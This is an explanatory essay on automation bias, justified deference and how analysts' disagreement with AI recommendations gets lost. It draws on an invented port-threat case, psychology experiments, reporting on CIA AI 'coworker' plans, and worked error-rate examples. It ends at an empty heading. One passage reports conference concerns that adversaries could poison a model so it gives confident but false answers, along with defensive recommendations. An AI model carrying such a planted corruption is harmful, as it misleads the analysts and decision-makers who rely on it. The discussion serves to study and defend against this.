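# Automation bias and the sidelining of dissenting analysts when AI recommendations are the default

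## Analysts, recommendations and defaults

Organisations increasingly use AI models to propose answers to questions that trained staff once answered unaided. An intelligence service may want to know how dangerous an armed group is, and a health insurer how many more days a patient needs in a nursing home. In some workplaces, the model's answer takes effect unless somebody objects. Staff who disagree then have to notice the problem, speak up, persuade others and live with the consequences, while colleagues who agree do not. Psychologists have studied part of this as automation bias, which means accepting automated output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. Economists have studied why people stick with defaults, and sociologists have studied what organisations do to members who bring unwelcome news.

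An analyst here is anyone whose job is to form judgements from evidence for others to act on, such as a clinician reviewing a file or an insurer's case manager. The intelligence officer is perhaps the clearest example, because the people who rely on the judgement can seldom check it. In *AI and Expertise*, Martin, a counterintelligence analyst writing under a pen name, describes how decision-makers delegate both observation and interpretation to an intelligence service. A policymaker cannot sit in on another country's deliberations, and a military planner cannot go and look at the enemy's missiles. They receive a finished judgement, and if somebody's disagreement with it was lost along the way, they have no easy way to find out.

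### An invented case

Suppose a government office watches for attacks on shipping and sends a report at four o'clock every afternoon to the people who decide how to guard the ports. A model processes the day's incoming material on each port and rates the threat as low, medium or high. Under the office's rules, the model's rating goes into the report unless an analyst files an objection. One day the model rates the threat to one port as low. An analyst has a message from a fairly new source, who describes men from an armed group renting a boatshed near the harbour and paying cash for fuel. She thinks the rating should be at least medium, and she has forty minutes left to file an objection.

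The case does not show who is right. The source may have made up the report, or may have seen only some fishermen. The model may have processed the same message and given it little weight for good reasons, or it may never have received the message.

The rating "low" is a recommendation, meaning an answer or action that a model proposes and a person is formally free to reject, though rejecting it can be difficult in practice. A filter that automatically deletes junk mail makes no recommendation in this sense, because no person decides whether to act on its output.

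The rating is also a default, meaning it takes effect unless someone changes it. A recommendation need not be a default. The office could keep the same model but leave the threat box empty until an analyst fills it in, with the model's rating displayed alongside. If the analyst was ill, busy or undecided, the report would then go out with a blank in it, and somebody would ring to ask why. Nobody rings under the current rule, because the report goes out with "low" in the box.

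An override is a decision that departs from the recommendation. Dissent is a stated disagreement with the recommendation. Either can happen without the other. If the analyst files an objection and the head of the desk reads it but keeps the rating at low, she has dissented without an override. If the head of the desk changes the rating to medium because a minister is visiting the port that week, that is an override, even though nobody has disputed the model's assessment of the evidence. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of how much disagreement there is in an office, although it is the easiest figure for a computer system to log.

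### Four points at which the disagreement can be lost

An analyst's disagreement can be lost at four points: it may never form, she may not voice it, nobody may consider it once she does, or her superiors may count it against her. This division organizes evidence from several fields. It is not an established theory, and real cases will not always follow this order or stop at only one point.

The disagreement never forms if, for instance, the analyst sees "low" beside the port's name, has thirty other ports to get through, and does not open the message about the boatshed. It also never forms if she opens the message after seeing the rating and takes it for gossip, which she might not have done had she read it first. Experiments on automation bias mostly concern this stage. Acting on a wrong automated recommendation despite evidence against it is a commission error, and missing a problem because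 the system did not flag it is an omission error. Neither leaves much trace. The objections file for that day is empty, as it would be if the analyst had read everything and agreed, or if she had practised justified deference, which is following the model because the evidence shows it is more likely to be right in this case. An auditor who finds no objections therefore learns very little about which of these happened.

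Suppose she disagrees. She has forty minutes, a form to fill in and thirty other ports to cover. If she objects and is wrong, her name is on the objection, but if she stays quiet and the model is wrong, it may be hard to trace the mistake to anyone. The override cost is the time, paperwork, blame or loss of standing that an analyst personally faces for departing from the default, and she may decide that a rented boatshed doesn't justify it. She may also notice that nobody else on the desk has objected and take their silence for agreement. This is a familiar problem in the study of groupthink, Irving Janis's term for a cohesive group's drive for agreement that crowds out realistic appraisal of alternatives.

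Analysts also hold back for reasons unrelated to AI. In The Straits Times' *'Little lily pads'*, two former officials and one current official say some analysts at US intelligence agencies avoid writing assessments that conflict with the White House's views, for fear of political retaliation. The officials are anonymous and did not say which topics the analysts avoid, so their account doesn't show how common this is. If their account is accurate, some analysts in these agencies already form judgements that they don't write down. A model's rating that stands by default could give cautious analysts another reason to stay silent.

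Filing the form does not guarantee that anyone considers the objection. It may reach the head of the desk too late, or sit in a database field that does not print. Even a head of desk who reads it carefully may ask whether the analyst can prove the model wrong, rather than which rating the evidence better supports. The analyst may also be arguing against a rating that comes with no explanation. NSDPI's *Expert Panel Scrutinizes the Tradecraft Implications of AI* (2026), an account from a research institute at the University of Virginia, reports that Amy McAuliffe, a visiting professor at the University of Notre Dame, told a panel in April 2026 that no AI system, in government or industry, can yet explain its decisions and reasoning. Language models will give reasons on request, but those reasons may not match whatever produced the answer. When the rating is unexplained, colleagues can challenge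 the source, date and inference in the analyst's objection but have nothing comparable to challenge in the rating.

The head of the desk can weigh an objection and still reject it. If they call the officer who handles the source, learn that the source has invented things before, and leave the rating at low, the objection has still served its purpose.

An analyst who objects can also be marginalised, meaning that she loses access, influence, standing or employment because of her dissent and not because of poor judgement. For example, she may be assigned the next month to a desk with no live reporting and left out of a meeting she used to attend. The cause is by far the hardest part of this definition to establish. If she has objected forty times in a year on weak evidence, a manager who gives her objections less weight may simply be doing a manager's job, and an outsider who sees only the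 new rota cannot tell. Her colleagues may not be able to tell either, but they will still draw a conclusion about whether to file objection forms, so her treatment can discourage them from objecting months later.

The main practical reason to keep the four points separate is that a remedy for one can be useless for another. A better objection form does not help an analyst who has not noticed a problem, and a rule against retaliation will not make a hurried head of desk read the material he is given.

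### Whistleblowing, refusal and error

Whistleblowing is the reporting of wrongdoing, often to somebody outside the chain of command, such as an inspector general or a regulator. Nobody at the shipping office has done anything wrong, since the rating may be mistaken even though everyone followed the rules. This matters legally because whistleblower laws mostly cover disclosures of wrongdoing or danger, and an honest disagreement over "low" and "medium" may fall outside them. A dissent can later turn into whistleblowing. If the port is attacked and the head of the desk deletes the analyst's objection to make the office look unanimous in the file, she is a whistleblower if she reports the deletion, whether or not she was right about the boatshed.

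An analyst who refuses to use AI objects to the tool itself. She might refuse out of principle, or because she distrusts the supplier or fears for her job. The analyst in the invented case uses the tool but disagrees with its rating for one port, and may have accepted its ratings for the thirty other ports that same afternoon. A manager can easily mistake her disagreement for a refusal to use AI. This harms her, because the disagreement can end up in her annual review as reluctance to adopt new technology.

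An ordinary error of judgement is a badly founded conclusion, and people make such errors both when they dissent and when they go along. If the analyst objected because she misread the date on the message and took a year-old report for a fresh one, her dissent would be an error. If she instead misread the date on a fresh warning, dismissed it as stale and let "low" stand, she would be making the same kind of error, but quite possibly nobody would ever hear of it. An organisation that runs on defaults will therefore tend to have a fuller record of mistakes by people who objected than by people who did not, and comparing the two groups from its files alone would make the second look better than it was.

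### Recommendations in intelligence work in late 2026

US intelligence agencies have used AI mainly at the stages before analysts make judgements. According to NSDPI, Wayne McCool, a former senior intelligence executive on the Virginia panel, said that much of the intelligence community had used it for years to automate tasks such as map-making and to help analysts digest overwhelming amounts of data. The CIA's OSIRIS platform uses language models to summarise open-source material and has a chatbot for analysts, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. A summary affects what an analyst sees, but it usually doesn't propose a conclusion.

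CIA deputy director Michael Ellis announced a more far-reaching plan on 9 April 2026, at an event held by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a Washington policy organisation. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reported that the agency will build AI "coworkers" into its analysts' platforms. They will help draft key judgments (the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment), compare drafts with the agency's tradecraft standards (its rules for sound analysis), and flag trends for people to review. Ellis said that within a decade officers will manage teams of AI agents, programs that carry out longer tasks on their own. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) quotes him as expecting the coworkers to be in all of the agency's analytic platforms within two years.

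Ellis said the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts". The agency's director, Ratcliffe (2026), similarly said in *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit*, "Only people can decide which path to follow." Both statements concern who has the authority to decide, which the analyst at the shipping office also has on paper.

A key judgment drafted by software is a recommendation, since the analyst is free to strike it out. Whether it is also a default depends mainly on what happens to the draft if she leaves it alone, but also on whether she writes down her own view before she sees the model's and who reads her reasons when she changes it. The reports of the speech do not include these details. "Help draft" could describe a tool that tidies a conclusion she has already reached, or one that fills in the conclusion for her to approve, and only the second comes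 close to the four o'clock rule. The tradecraft check could also put dissent at a disadvantage. A dissenting draft would presumably go through the same check as any other, and a poor result could count against it before a colleague had read it. Nothing in the reported speech suggests that the agency intends this, but a design can have this effect without anybody intending it.

Ellis said that the CIA had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, but accounts differ on how much people were involved. Semafor reported that no human was involved, and The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*, relaying Politico, called the report fully autonomous. The host's summary of the event, SCSP's *AI+Intelligence Summit*, calls it "AI-assisted". The difference matters because people producing the report with AI assistance would have been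 in a position to disagree with its contents before it was finished, while perhaps nobody was if the press accounts are right. The question can't be settled without a description of how the agency made the report.

Officials, meanwhile, are pushing for speed. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed a national security memorandum to speed up the use of advanced AI across the military and the intelligence agencies (Government Executive, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, 2026). Ratcliffe told his audience that the CIA would take "smart risks" and correct course as it went, and complained of a culture that had too often put process ahead of speed. By September, *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) was describing changes at the CIA, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency to support rapid adoption.

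Speed matters in intelligence because a correct warning is worth little if it arrives late, but it also leaves analysts less time to work. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that digital platforms that reward speed and legibility can gradually and unintentionally make deeper understanding and restraint harder to sustain, and that this pressure rarely causes immediate errors. If he is right, dissent could decline in an office for a long time before anything went visibly wrong.

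SCSP reports that speakers at the April event raised automation bias as a concern when discussing adversaries who might poison a model so that it gives confident but false answers. Experts there recommended treating data as critical infrastructure and using small language models trained on vetted material. These measures would make a model's output more trustworthy but would do little for an analyst who disagrees with a model that hasn't been tampered with.

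## Automation bias and how it differs from justified deference

If the analyst at the shipping office leaves "low" in the report, she may be relying on the model too much, or she may have good reason to trust it. Psychologists have tried to distinguish these cases since the early 1990s, at first with pilots in simulators and more recently with pathologists, army cadets and members of the public advised by AI.

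### What counts as automation bias

Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined automation bias in 1998 as the omission and commission errors people make when they use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut, and a cue is anything the system displays, such as a warning, a suggested action or a rating. The absence of a warning can also be a cue, as when a pilot assumes nothing is wrong because no alarm has sounded.

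Following a wrong automated cue counts as bias only if the person could have known better. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) argue in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* that evidence against the cue has to be available. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction while his flight instruments visibly contradict it may be showing automation bias. If no instrument contradicts it, the same mistake results from bad information. By this standard, the shipping analyst cannot show automation bias by failing to consider a message that never reached her.

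Jovchevski and colleagues also separate weak automation bias, in which people follow the system without consulting readily available evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they see the evidence and follow the system anyway. They liken the weak form to negligence and argue that in the strong form, people treat the system as a higher authority than their own judgement. A reminder to open the message might help an analyst who hadn't looked at it, but it wouldn't help one who had read it and decided that the model must be right.

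Researchers disagree about whether people do this to save effort or because they trust machines too much. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick favoured the effort explanation in 2000, after finding only a weak link between commission errors and the belief that computers make better decisions. As Jovchevski and colleagues point out, that belief had strongly predicted errors in earlier work by Skitka, but participants in that work had all the relevant information in front of them. Trust may therefore matter most when people already have the contrary evidence, and effort may matter most when they have to look for it.

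Jovchevski and colleagues exclude errors caused by an unreasonable workload from automation bias. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to list potential targets. They cite evidence that analysts sometimes spent only a few seconds on each target, and argue that if the analysts had no reasonable chance to check, the resulting deaths came from misuse of the system rather than automation bias. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of decisions taken in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept. On either account, an investigator who looked only for bias in individual analysts would miss the role of the people who set the workload and the rules.

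### Complacency, anchoring and algorithm aversion

Complacency is a lapse in monitoring, in which an operator assumes that a system is working and stops checking it. This can continue for years without an error if the system doesn't fail. Automation bias, by contrast, shows up in a particular decision. Not everyone accepts this distinction. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat the terms as interchangeable for simplicity, but they note that some researchers find different causes for the two and others see the same mental processes behind both.

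Anchoring is the pull that a first piece of information exerts on a later judgement, even if the information is wrong or irrelevant. Suppose a pathologist puts the share of tumour cells in a sample at 40%, sees a model's figure of 20%, and settles on 30%. Psychologists express the pull as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

The weight here is (30 − 40) ÷ (20 − 40), or 0.5. A weight of 0 means the pathologist ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

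*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that moving about halfway towards advice, a weight of 0.5, is generally rational if the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate, and that people on average move only about 30% of the way. A better sign of bias is that people keep moving towards the advice when it is bad.

Algorithm aversion is the opposite of automation bias: people reject an algorithm's advice in favour of their own judgement, despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Staff who learned to distrust every recommendation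 would make more errors of this kind.

### Why agreement with a model does not show bias

Suppose two analysts each accept 96 of a model's 100 ratings. One read the messages for every port and reached the same rating as the model 96 times. The other read none of the messages and changed four ratings because a colleague called about them. The log shows 96% agreement for both. If the model is usually right and most ports are quiet, a careful analyst should agree with it nearly all the time.

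Experimenters get round this by recording what a person thinks before the model's advice appears. They also need to know the right answer, which is easy in a simulator and often impossible in intelligence work. When a question has two possible answers, they can then sort disagreements between the person and the model by which of them was right.

| First judgement | Model's advice | Person keeps the first judgement | Person switches to the advice |
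|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct rejection | Commission error, the usual measure of automation bias |
| Wrong | Right | Missed correction, which some researchers count as algorithm aversion | Correct use of advice |

Switching from a correct first judgement to a model's wrong advice is the most telling sign of automation bias, because the person already had the right answer and would presumably have kept it without the model. A single switch proves little, though, because deferring to a model that is right nineteen times in twenty can be reasonable even when the model turns out to be wrong. The case for bias is stronger when someone switches this way repeatedly, could have checked the advice, and knew which source was more reliable.

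This measure cannot detect omission errors, because when the system gives no advice, there is nothing to switch to. It also requires a judgement made before seeing the advice. The shipping analyst sees "low" before she reads anything, so nobody, including her, knows what she would have thought without it.

### The founding experiments

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, used a simulated engine shutdown to study how checklists affect pilots' decisions. Electronic checklists can track items that a crew has skipped, but the researchers suspected that they might also create new problems. Jovchevski and colleagues report that an automated checklist in the simulation wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire, and 75% complied even though other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Because 25% of pilots with a traditional checklist made the same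 mistake, the difference of 50 percentage points is a better measure of the automated checklist's effect than the 75%.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick looked for similar errors among students in their 1999 paper, "Does automation bias decision-making?" According to Aviation Today (2000), they divided 80 student volunteers into two groups and gave one group an automated aid. Skitka describes an experiment of the same design in more detail in *Automation*, her final report to NASA. Each student flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes, using a joystick to follow a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Over the eight flights, students had to respond to 100 events by pressing a button.

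Students in the automated group had a monitor that announced these events and recommended a response. It stayed silent on six of them, and on another six its recommendation contradicted the gauges or map. The researchers had told the students that the monitor could be wrong and that the other instruments were always accurate, so following the monitor against the instruments could not count as justified deference. This makes the experiment a cleaner test of bias than most later ones.

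On average, the students with the monitor missed 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while the students without one missed 0.18. The students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations. Only one followed none, and 23% followed all six.

But these students did better overall, with about 89 correct responses out of 100 against 84. They gained about eleven correct responses on the 88 events where the monitor worked and lost about six on the twelve where it failed. So an organisation can have a serious problem with automation bias and still be better off with the automation.

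The students estimated the monitor's accuracy at about 82%, when it was actually 94%. They followed its mistakes even though they underrated it, which suggests that overtrust isn't the whole explanation.

If people make these errors to save effort, making them answer for the results might help. In the 1998 study that supplied the definition of automation bias, Mosier, Skitka and Heers varied how accountable pilots were for their performance and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more often and make fewer errors. But the researchers noticed this only in a later analysis, and conscientious pilots may feel accountable and check their instruments whatever anyone tells them. Pilots also tended to "remember" expected cues that had never appeared, so staff who are asked afterwards whether they checked the evidence may sincerely misremember.

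Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had more success in 2000, when they found that participants made fewer errors if held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, also lists accountability, along with task and interface, among the factors that seem to affect how strong automation bias is and how long it lasts. It probably matters what people are accountable for. At the shipping office, an analyst has to explain herself only if she objects, so she is accountable for disagreeing with the model rather than for being right.

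### Experiments with AI advice

Most of the foundational research on automation bias involved systems much simpler than current AI. Romeo and Conti reviewed 35 studies published between January 2015 and April 2025, with 19,774 participants, to see whether the bias persists when the advice comes from AI. They confirmed some of the older findings about trust and attention, and also found that the bias depends on professional expertise, knowledge of AI, and how hard the output is to verify.

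A more accurate model doesn't necessarily reduce the bias. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who reported that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. As a model improves, it makes fewer mistakes, but people may become less likely to catch those that remain.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants reviewed suggestions labelled as AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they viewed AI more favourably. According to earlier research summarised by Jovchevski and colleagues, people also tend to show more bias when a system recommends a specific action than when it only supports their own analysis. A CIA "coworker" that proposes a key judgment might therefore be riskier than one that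 sorts the evidence for it.

Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over fifteen years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images. Two weeks later the experts judged the same images again, this time with an AI estimate on the screen. A sample needs at least 25% tumour cells to contain enough tumour DNA for direct sequencing, so the researchers counted an estimate as right if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true figure.

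In 67 of the 560 AI-aided estimates, an expert crossed the 25% line to agree with the AI. The expert corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all aided estimates. That is in line with the 6% to 11% that earlier medical studies found. Average accuracy still improved, and without a time limit, the experts' estimates were off by 13.6 percentage points on their own and by 11.7 with the AI. Both results are possible because an expert can move closer to the truth on most images and still end up on the wrong side of the line on a few.

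The denominator of the 7% figure includes cases where the AI was right and cases where the expert was wrong to begin with. Nobody could have switched from right to wrong in those cases, so the rate among the rest must have been higher. But no expert repeated the task without the AI, and people seldom give exactly the same estimates two weeks apart, so some of the 38 might have switched from right to wrong anyway.

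The experts gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55 in the researchers' statistical model), which could simply be sensible averaging. They also moved towards the AI's figure, though less strongly, when it was further from the truth than their own, which is better evidence of anchoring.

In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave 236 cadets at West Point, the US Military Academy, a task that members of the public in nine countries had done in 2022. They compared the cadets with the 702 members of the public who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile by its wings and tail. They then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had "undergone extensive testing and training"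 or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right.

In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the cadets switched to wrong AI advice in 3.9% of all trials and the public in 9.0%, again including trials where the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for age, practice scores and other differences.

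Training may explain the gap, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of their practice answers right, while the public got 52%, close to the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Many of the public's correct first answers were therefore probably lucky guesses, and giving up a guess to follow advice shows little bias.

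Neither the cadets nor the public switched significantly more often for an AI than for a human analyst. If people defer to a colleague about as readily as to a machine, some of what researchers call automation bias may be ordinary deference to advice. The cadets switched more often when the adviser was described as well tested (8.5% of cases) than when it was not (4.6%), while the public's rates were almost equal (11.7% and 11.4%). These rates are uncertain because the paper's summary table gives higher overall switching rates than its text, but the cadets switched less than the public in both.

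Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response to testing as a sign of well-calibrated trust. That would be reasonable in the field, where a well-tested system is usually more reliable. In the experiment, however, the description gave no indication of reliability because the researchers randomly decided whether the advice would be right.

The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. This conclusion is less convincing, because the cadets' figure rests on 516 trials, roughly the number of easier rounds with AI advice that the whole experiment would have produced. The count therefore seems to include rounds where the advice confirmed a cadet's correct first answer, and keeping that answer is not evidence of algorithm aversion.

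### Time pressure, expertise and explanations

In the pathology experiment, automation bias was equally common with and without time pressure, even though people in a hurry have less attention to spare for checking. Half of the estimates had a ten-second countdown, and the experts switched from right to wrong 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. They did rely on the AI more when they were hurried, with an average of 0.54 against 0.48 on a scale where 1 means full adoption.

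When they switched from a right answer to a wrong one, their estimates were also less accurate under the countdown, off by an average of 28 percentage points compared with 19 without it. Rosbach and colleagues take this to mean that time pressure made the bias more severe. But there were only nineteen cases in each condition and the errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Earlier experiments don't settle the question, because time pressure increased reliance on automation in some and reduced it in others.

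Part of the disagreement may come from how experimenters create time pressure. A countdown limits how long a person can look at an image. In a real laboratory, as Rosbach and colleagues note, the pressure comes from the number of cases waiting, which may tempt people not to look closely. The shipping analyst, with thirty other ports to cover in forty minutes, faces the second kind of pressure.

Studies disagree on whether experience protects against automation bias. More experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. In a 2023 study of mammogram readings that Jovchevski and colleagues describe, wrong advice reduced accuracy among radiologists at every level of experience, but the less experienced ones were more likely to follow it. But among the pilots in the 1998 study, the experienced ones were more prone to omission errors. One possible reason is that experienced pathologists have read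 enough slides to contradict a wrong figure, while experienced pilots have learned that cockpit alarms nearly always work.

Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced staff may ignore accurate advice, so relying less on a model does not necessarily mean judging better. Expertise can also fade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of AI-assisted diagnosis. Staff who lose skills may no longer notice what the model has missed.

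Explanations may not help people catch a model's mistakes. Romeo and Conti found that explanations can make a system more acceptable to its users, but often don't make decisions more accurate. Explanations that are too technical, demanding or simple may even strengthen misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

Other researchers have found that explanations do reduce over-reliance under some conditions. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that check software for security flaws, surveys earlier research and reports that explanations help when verifying the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. If the shipping model's explanation was that the source's last three reports had proved false, the analyst could look them up. If the explanation referred to "the overall pattern of activity", she would have to redo the whole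 assessment to test it, and might just find the phrase reassuring.

The effort people put into checking a recommendation and the effort needed to correct it also appear to have opposite effects. Romeo and Conti conclude that more verification effort makes people less complacent, while participants in the experiment with 2,784 people corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took more effort. An office can encourage its analysts to check thoroughly and still make it easy for them to change a rating. One way to encourage checking is to ask people to decide before they see the model's answer.

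### What the experiments leave out

Most of these experiments tested one person working alone at a screen, although Skitka's NASA project also included two-person crews. The students took part for course credit and the cadets for bonus points worth 0.1% of the marks in a course. The pathologists were volunteers, and no patient was waiting for their results. None of the participants had to contradict a system their manager had chosen, or work the next day beside colleagues who had accepted its advice.

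Keeping one's own answer also took almost no effort. A cadet who rejected the advice only had to confirm his original choice, whereas the shipping analyst has to file an objection to keep hers. The experiment in which some corrections took extra effort is closest to her situation, but its participants risked nothing at work by correcting the AI.

Researchers in these experiments generally treat a person's final answer as their belief, which is reasonable when nobody has a motive to hide a disagreement. But an analyst in an office might write down "medium", see the model's "low", still think "medium", and let "low" stand because objecting isn't worth the trouble. If the model was wrong, she would count in the data as a case of automation bias, although she had weighed the evidence correctly and only kept her disagreement to herself.

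Romeo and Conti could not have picked up much of this, because they included only quantitative experiments, not qualitative research such as interviews with staff. Kahn and colleagues do raise the organisational problem at the end of their paper. They write that if standard procedures have military personnel trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior commanders' decisions, not operator bias. They suggest studying this with teams in a laboratory.

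## What a dissent is worth when the model is usually right

Analysts who disagree with a good model are usually wrong. The head of the desk at the shipping office could use this to argue that the office should discourage the analyst with the boatshed message from objecting. The model has a better record than she does, so changing the rating every time she objects would make the office's reports less accurate.

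Most of this argument holds up, at least in the jobs researchers have studied. Its conclusion is weak, because an office can listen to an objection without acting on it.

### Whether models beat experts

Psychologists were already comparing experts with statistical formulas when the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book on the subject in 1954. His 1996 preface, quoted in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, cites a review of 136 such studies from many fields. No more than 5% favoured the expert.

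Language models now compete with experts at tasks that a simple formula could not attempt. Epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while internal medicine physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of them. The gap is large, though the subset may have been harder or easier than the rest. The researchers who make this case for AI also dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear AI advantage, because 80 of them used older versions of ChatGPT. That's a fair reason to doubt that the meta-analysis describes current models, but it doesn't show that current models would do better in the same tests.

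A model can also be better on average but poor on the cases that people argue about. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) includes a low-confidence subset of 122 questions, where the researchers say human judgement is most needed. The AI answered only 46 of them correctly. An analyst who knew only the model's overall record would defer to it too readily on these questions.

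Average accuracy is especially misleading when one answer is nearly always right. Suppose the shipping office makes 1,000 ratings and ten of them concern ports under real threat. A model that rated every port "low" would be 99% accurate but miss all ten threats. An analyst who caught eight of the ten and raised 30 false alarms would be about 97% accurate but much more useful.

### A worked example with 1,000 cases

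Suppose that the model is right in 90% of 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the analyst is right in 80%. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so she is no more likely to be wrong when the model is wrong than when it is right.

The model and the analyst are both right in 720 cases (80% of the model's 900 correct answers). The model alone is right in 180, the analyst alone is right in 80, and both are wrong in 20. Because there are only two possible answers, they agree whenever both are wrong, which leaves 260 disagreements. The analyst is right in 80 of these, or 31%, so the head of the desk is correct that the model is right in most disagreements. If the office always followed the analyst, it would make 200 errors instead of 100.

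Those 80 cases are also four fifths of the model's 100 errors. The model is wrong in 31% of the cases she disputes and in under 3% of the cases where she agrees with it. If the office reviewed the 260 cases she disputes, it would review 80 of the model's errors, compared with an expected 26 if it chose 260 cases at random.

Now suppose a review settles each disputed case and gets 95% of them right. The number of errors left is:

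errors = cases where both are wrong + (disputed cases × the review's error rate)

The remaining errors come to 20 + (260 × 0.05), or 33, down from 100. The review rejects 175 of the analyst's 260 objections, and the office still removes two thirds of its errors.

Hearing a dissent means only that somebody who can change the answer considers the analyst's evidence. The argument against protecting dissent rests on equating this with granting an override. In the example, granting every override doubles the errors, while hearing every dissent cuts them by two thirds.

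The benefit depends on the analyst forming her own view. If she copies the model in half of the cases, chosen at random, she disputes only 130 and is right in 40 of them. The model's 50 errors in the copied half go unnoticed. The errors she shares with the model in the other half, plus the review's mistakes there, bring the office's total to about 67, twice as many as when she judged every case herself. Her personal accuracy rises from 80% to 85% because the model is more accurate than she is, so a manager who scored analysts individually would conclude that she had improved.

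A better model makes dissent less valuable. When the model is right in 98% of cases, the analyst disputes 212 cases and is right in only 16 of them.

| | Model right in 90% of cases | Model right in 98% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Disputed cases | 260 | 212 |
| Disputes in which the analyst is right | 80 (31%) | 16 (8%) |
| Errors if the model's answer always stands | 100 | 20 |
| Errors if the analyst always gets her way | 200 | 200 |
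| Errors after a review that is 80% accurate | 72 | 46 |
| Errors after a review that is 90% accurate | 46 | 25 |
| Errors after a review that is 95% accurate | 33 | 15 |

Reviewing disputes reduces errors only if the review is wrong less often than the analyst is right. With the weaker model, the review can be wrong in up to 31% of disputes before it does more harm than good. With the stronger model, the limit is about 8%, so a review that is 90% accurate makes things worse. A review that is 95% accurate still helps, but the office has to hold nearly 40 reviews for each error it removes, compared with about four with the weaker model.

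### Shared errors, imperfect reviews and unequal costs

The independence assumption overstates the analyst's value, because she and the model often work from the same material and may both be misled if it is wrong. Suppose they are both wrong in 60 cases instead of 20, with each as accurate overall as before. She then catches only 40 of the model's errors, and the 95% review leaves 69 errors instead of 33.

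People can also misread a model's agreement with them. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses correlation neglect, the mistake of treating a recommendation as separate evidence even though it draws on facts the person already has. If the analyst thinks a port is safe because of a statement from the harbour authority, and the model's "low" rating rests on the same statement, the rating should add little to her confidence. In the paper's analysis, whether the person, the AI or the two together should make the decision depends on this neglect and on how much information the person and the AI have in common.

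*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared two arrangements across ten datasets in which the AI was right 77% of the time. In one, a person answered, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. In the other, a person and the AI answered independently, and a second person broke the tie if they disagreed. The second arrangement was more accurate. Tiebreakers tended to side with the AI when it was right, whereas people in the first arrangement seldom changed a wrong answer after seeing correct advice.

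This result is less encouraging for dissenters than it looks. When the AI was wrong, people answering independently tended to give similar answers, so the tiebreakers had fewer useful disagreements to review. The tiebreakers were also worse at rejecting wrong AI answers than people who saw the AI's advice directly. Most of the gain came from their overruling people who had wrongly disagreed with the AI.

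A 95% accurate review may also be impossible for some questions. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) distinguishes diagnostic tasks, where people could in principle know the answer, from prognostic tasks, which concern future events. A phone call can settle whether the boatshed source is a known liar, but nobody can find out by four o'clock whether the men will attack a ship next week. A review of the second question might be little more accurate than the analyst's own guess.

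The example also treats all errors as equally bad. If the analyst is right in 31% of the disputes where she wants a higher rating, raising the rating makes sense whenever a missed attack is more than about twice as bad as guarding a port unnecessarily. If she is right in only 8%, a missed attack has to be more than about twelve times as bad. An office could therefore sensibly grant an override while believing that the analyst is probably wrong, but the decision would look like a mistake in its accuracy figures.

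### Broken legs

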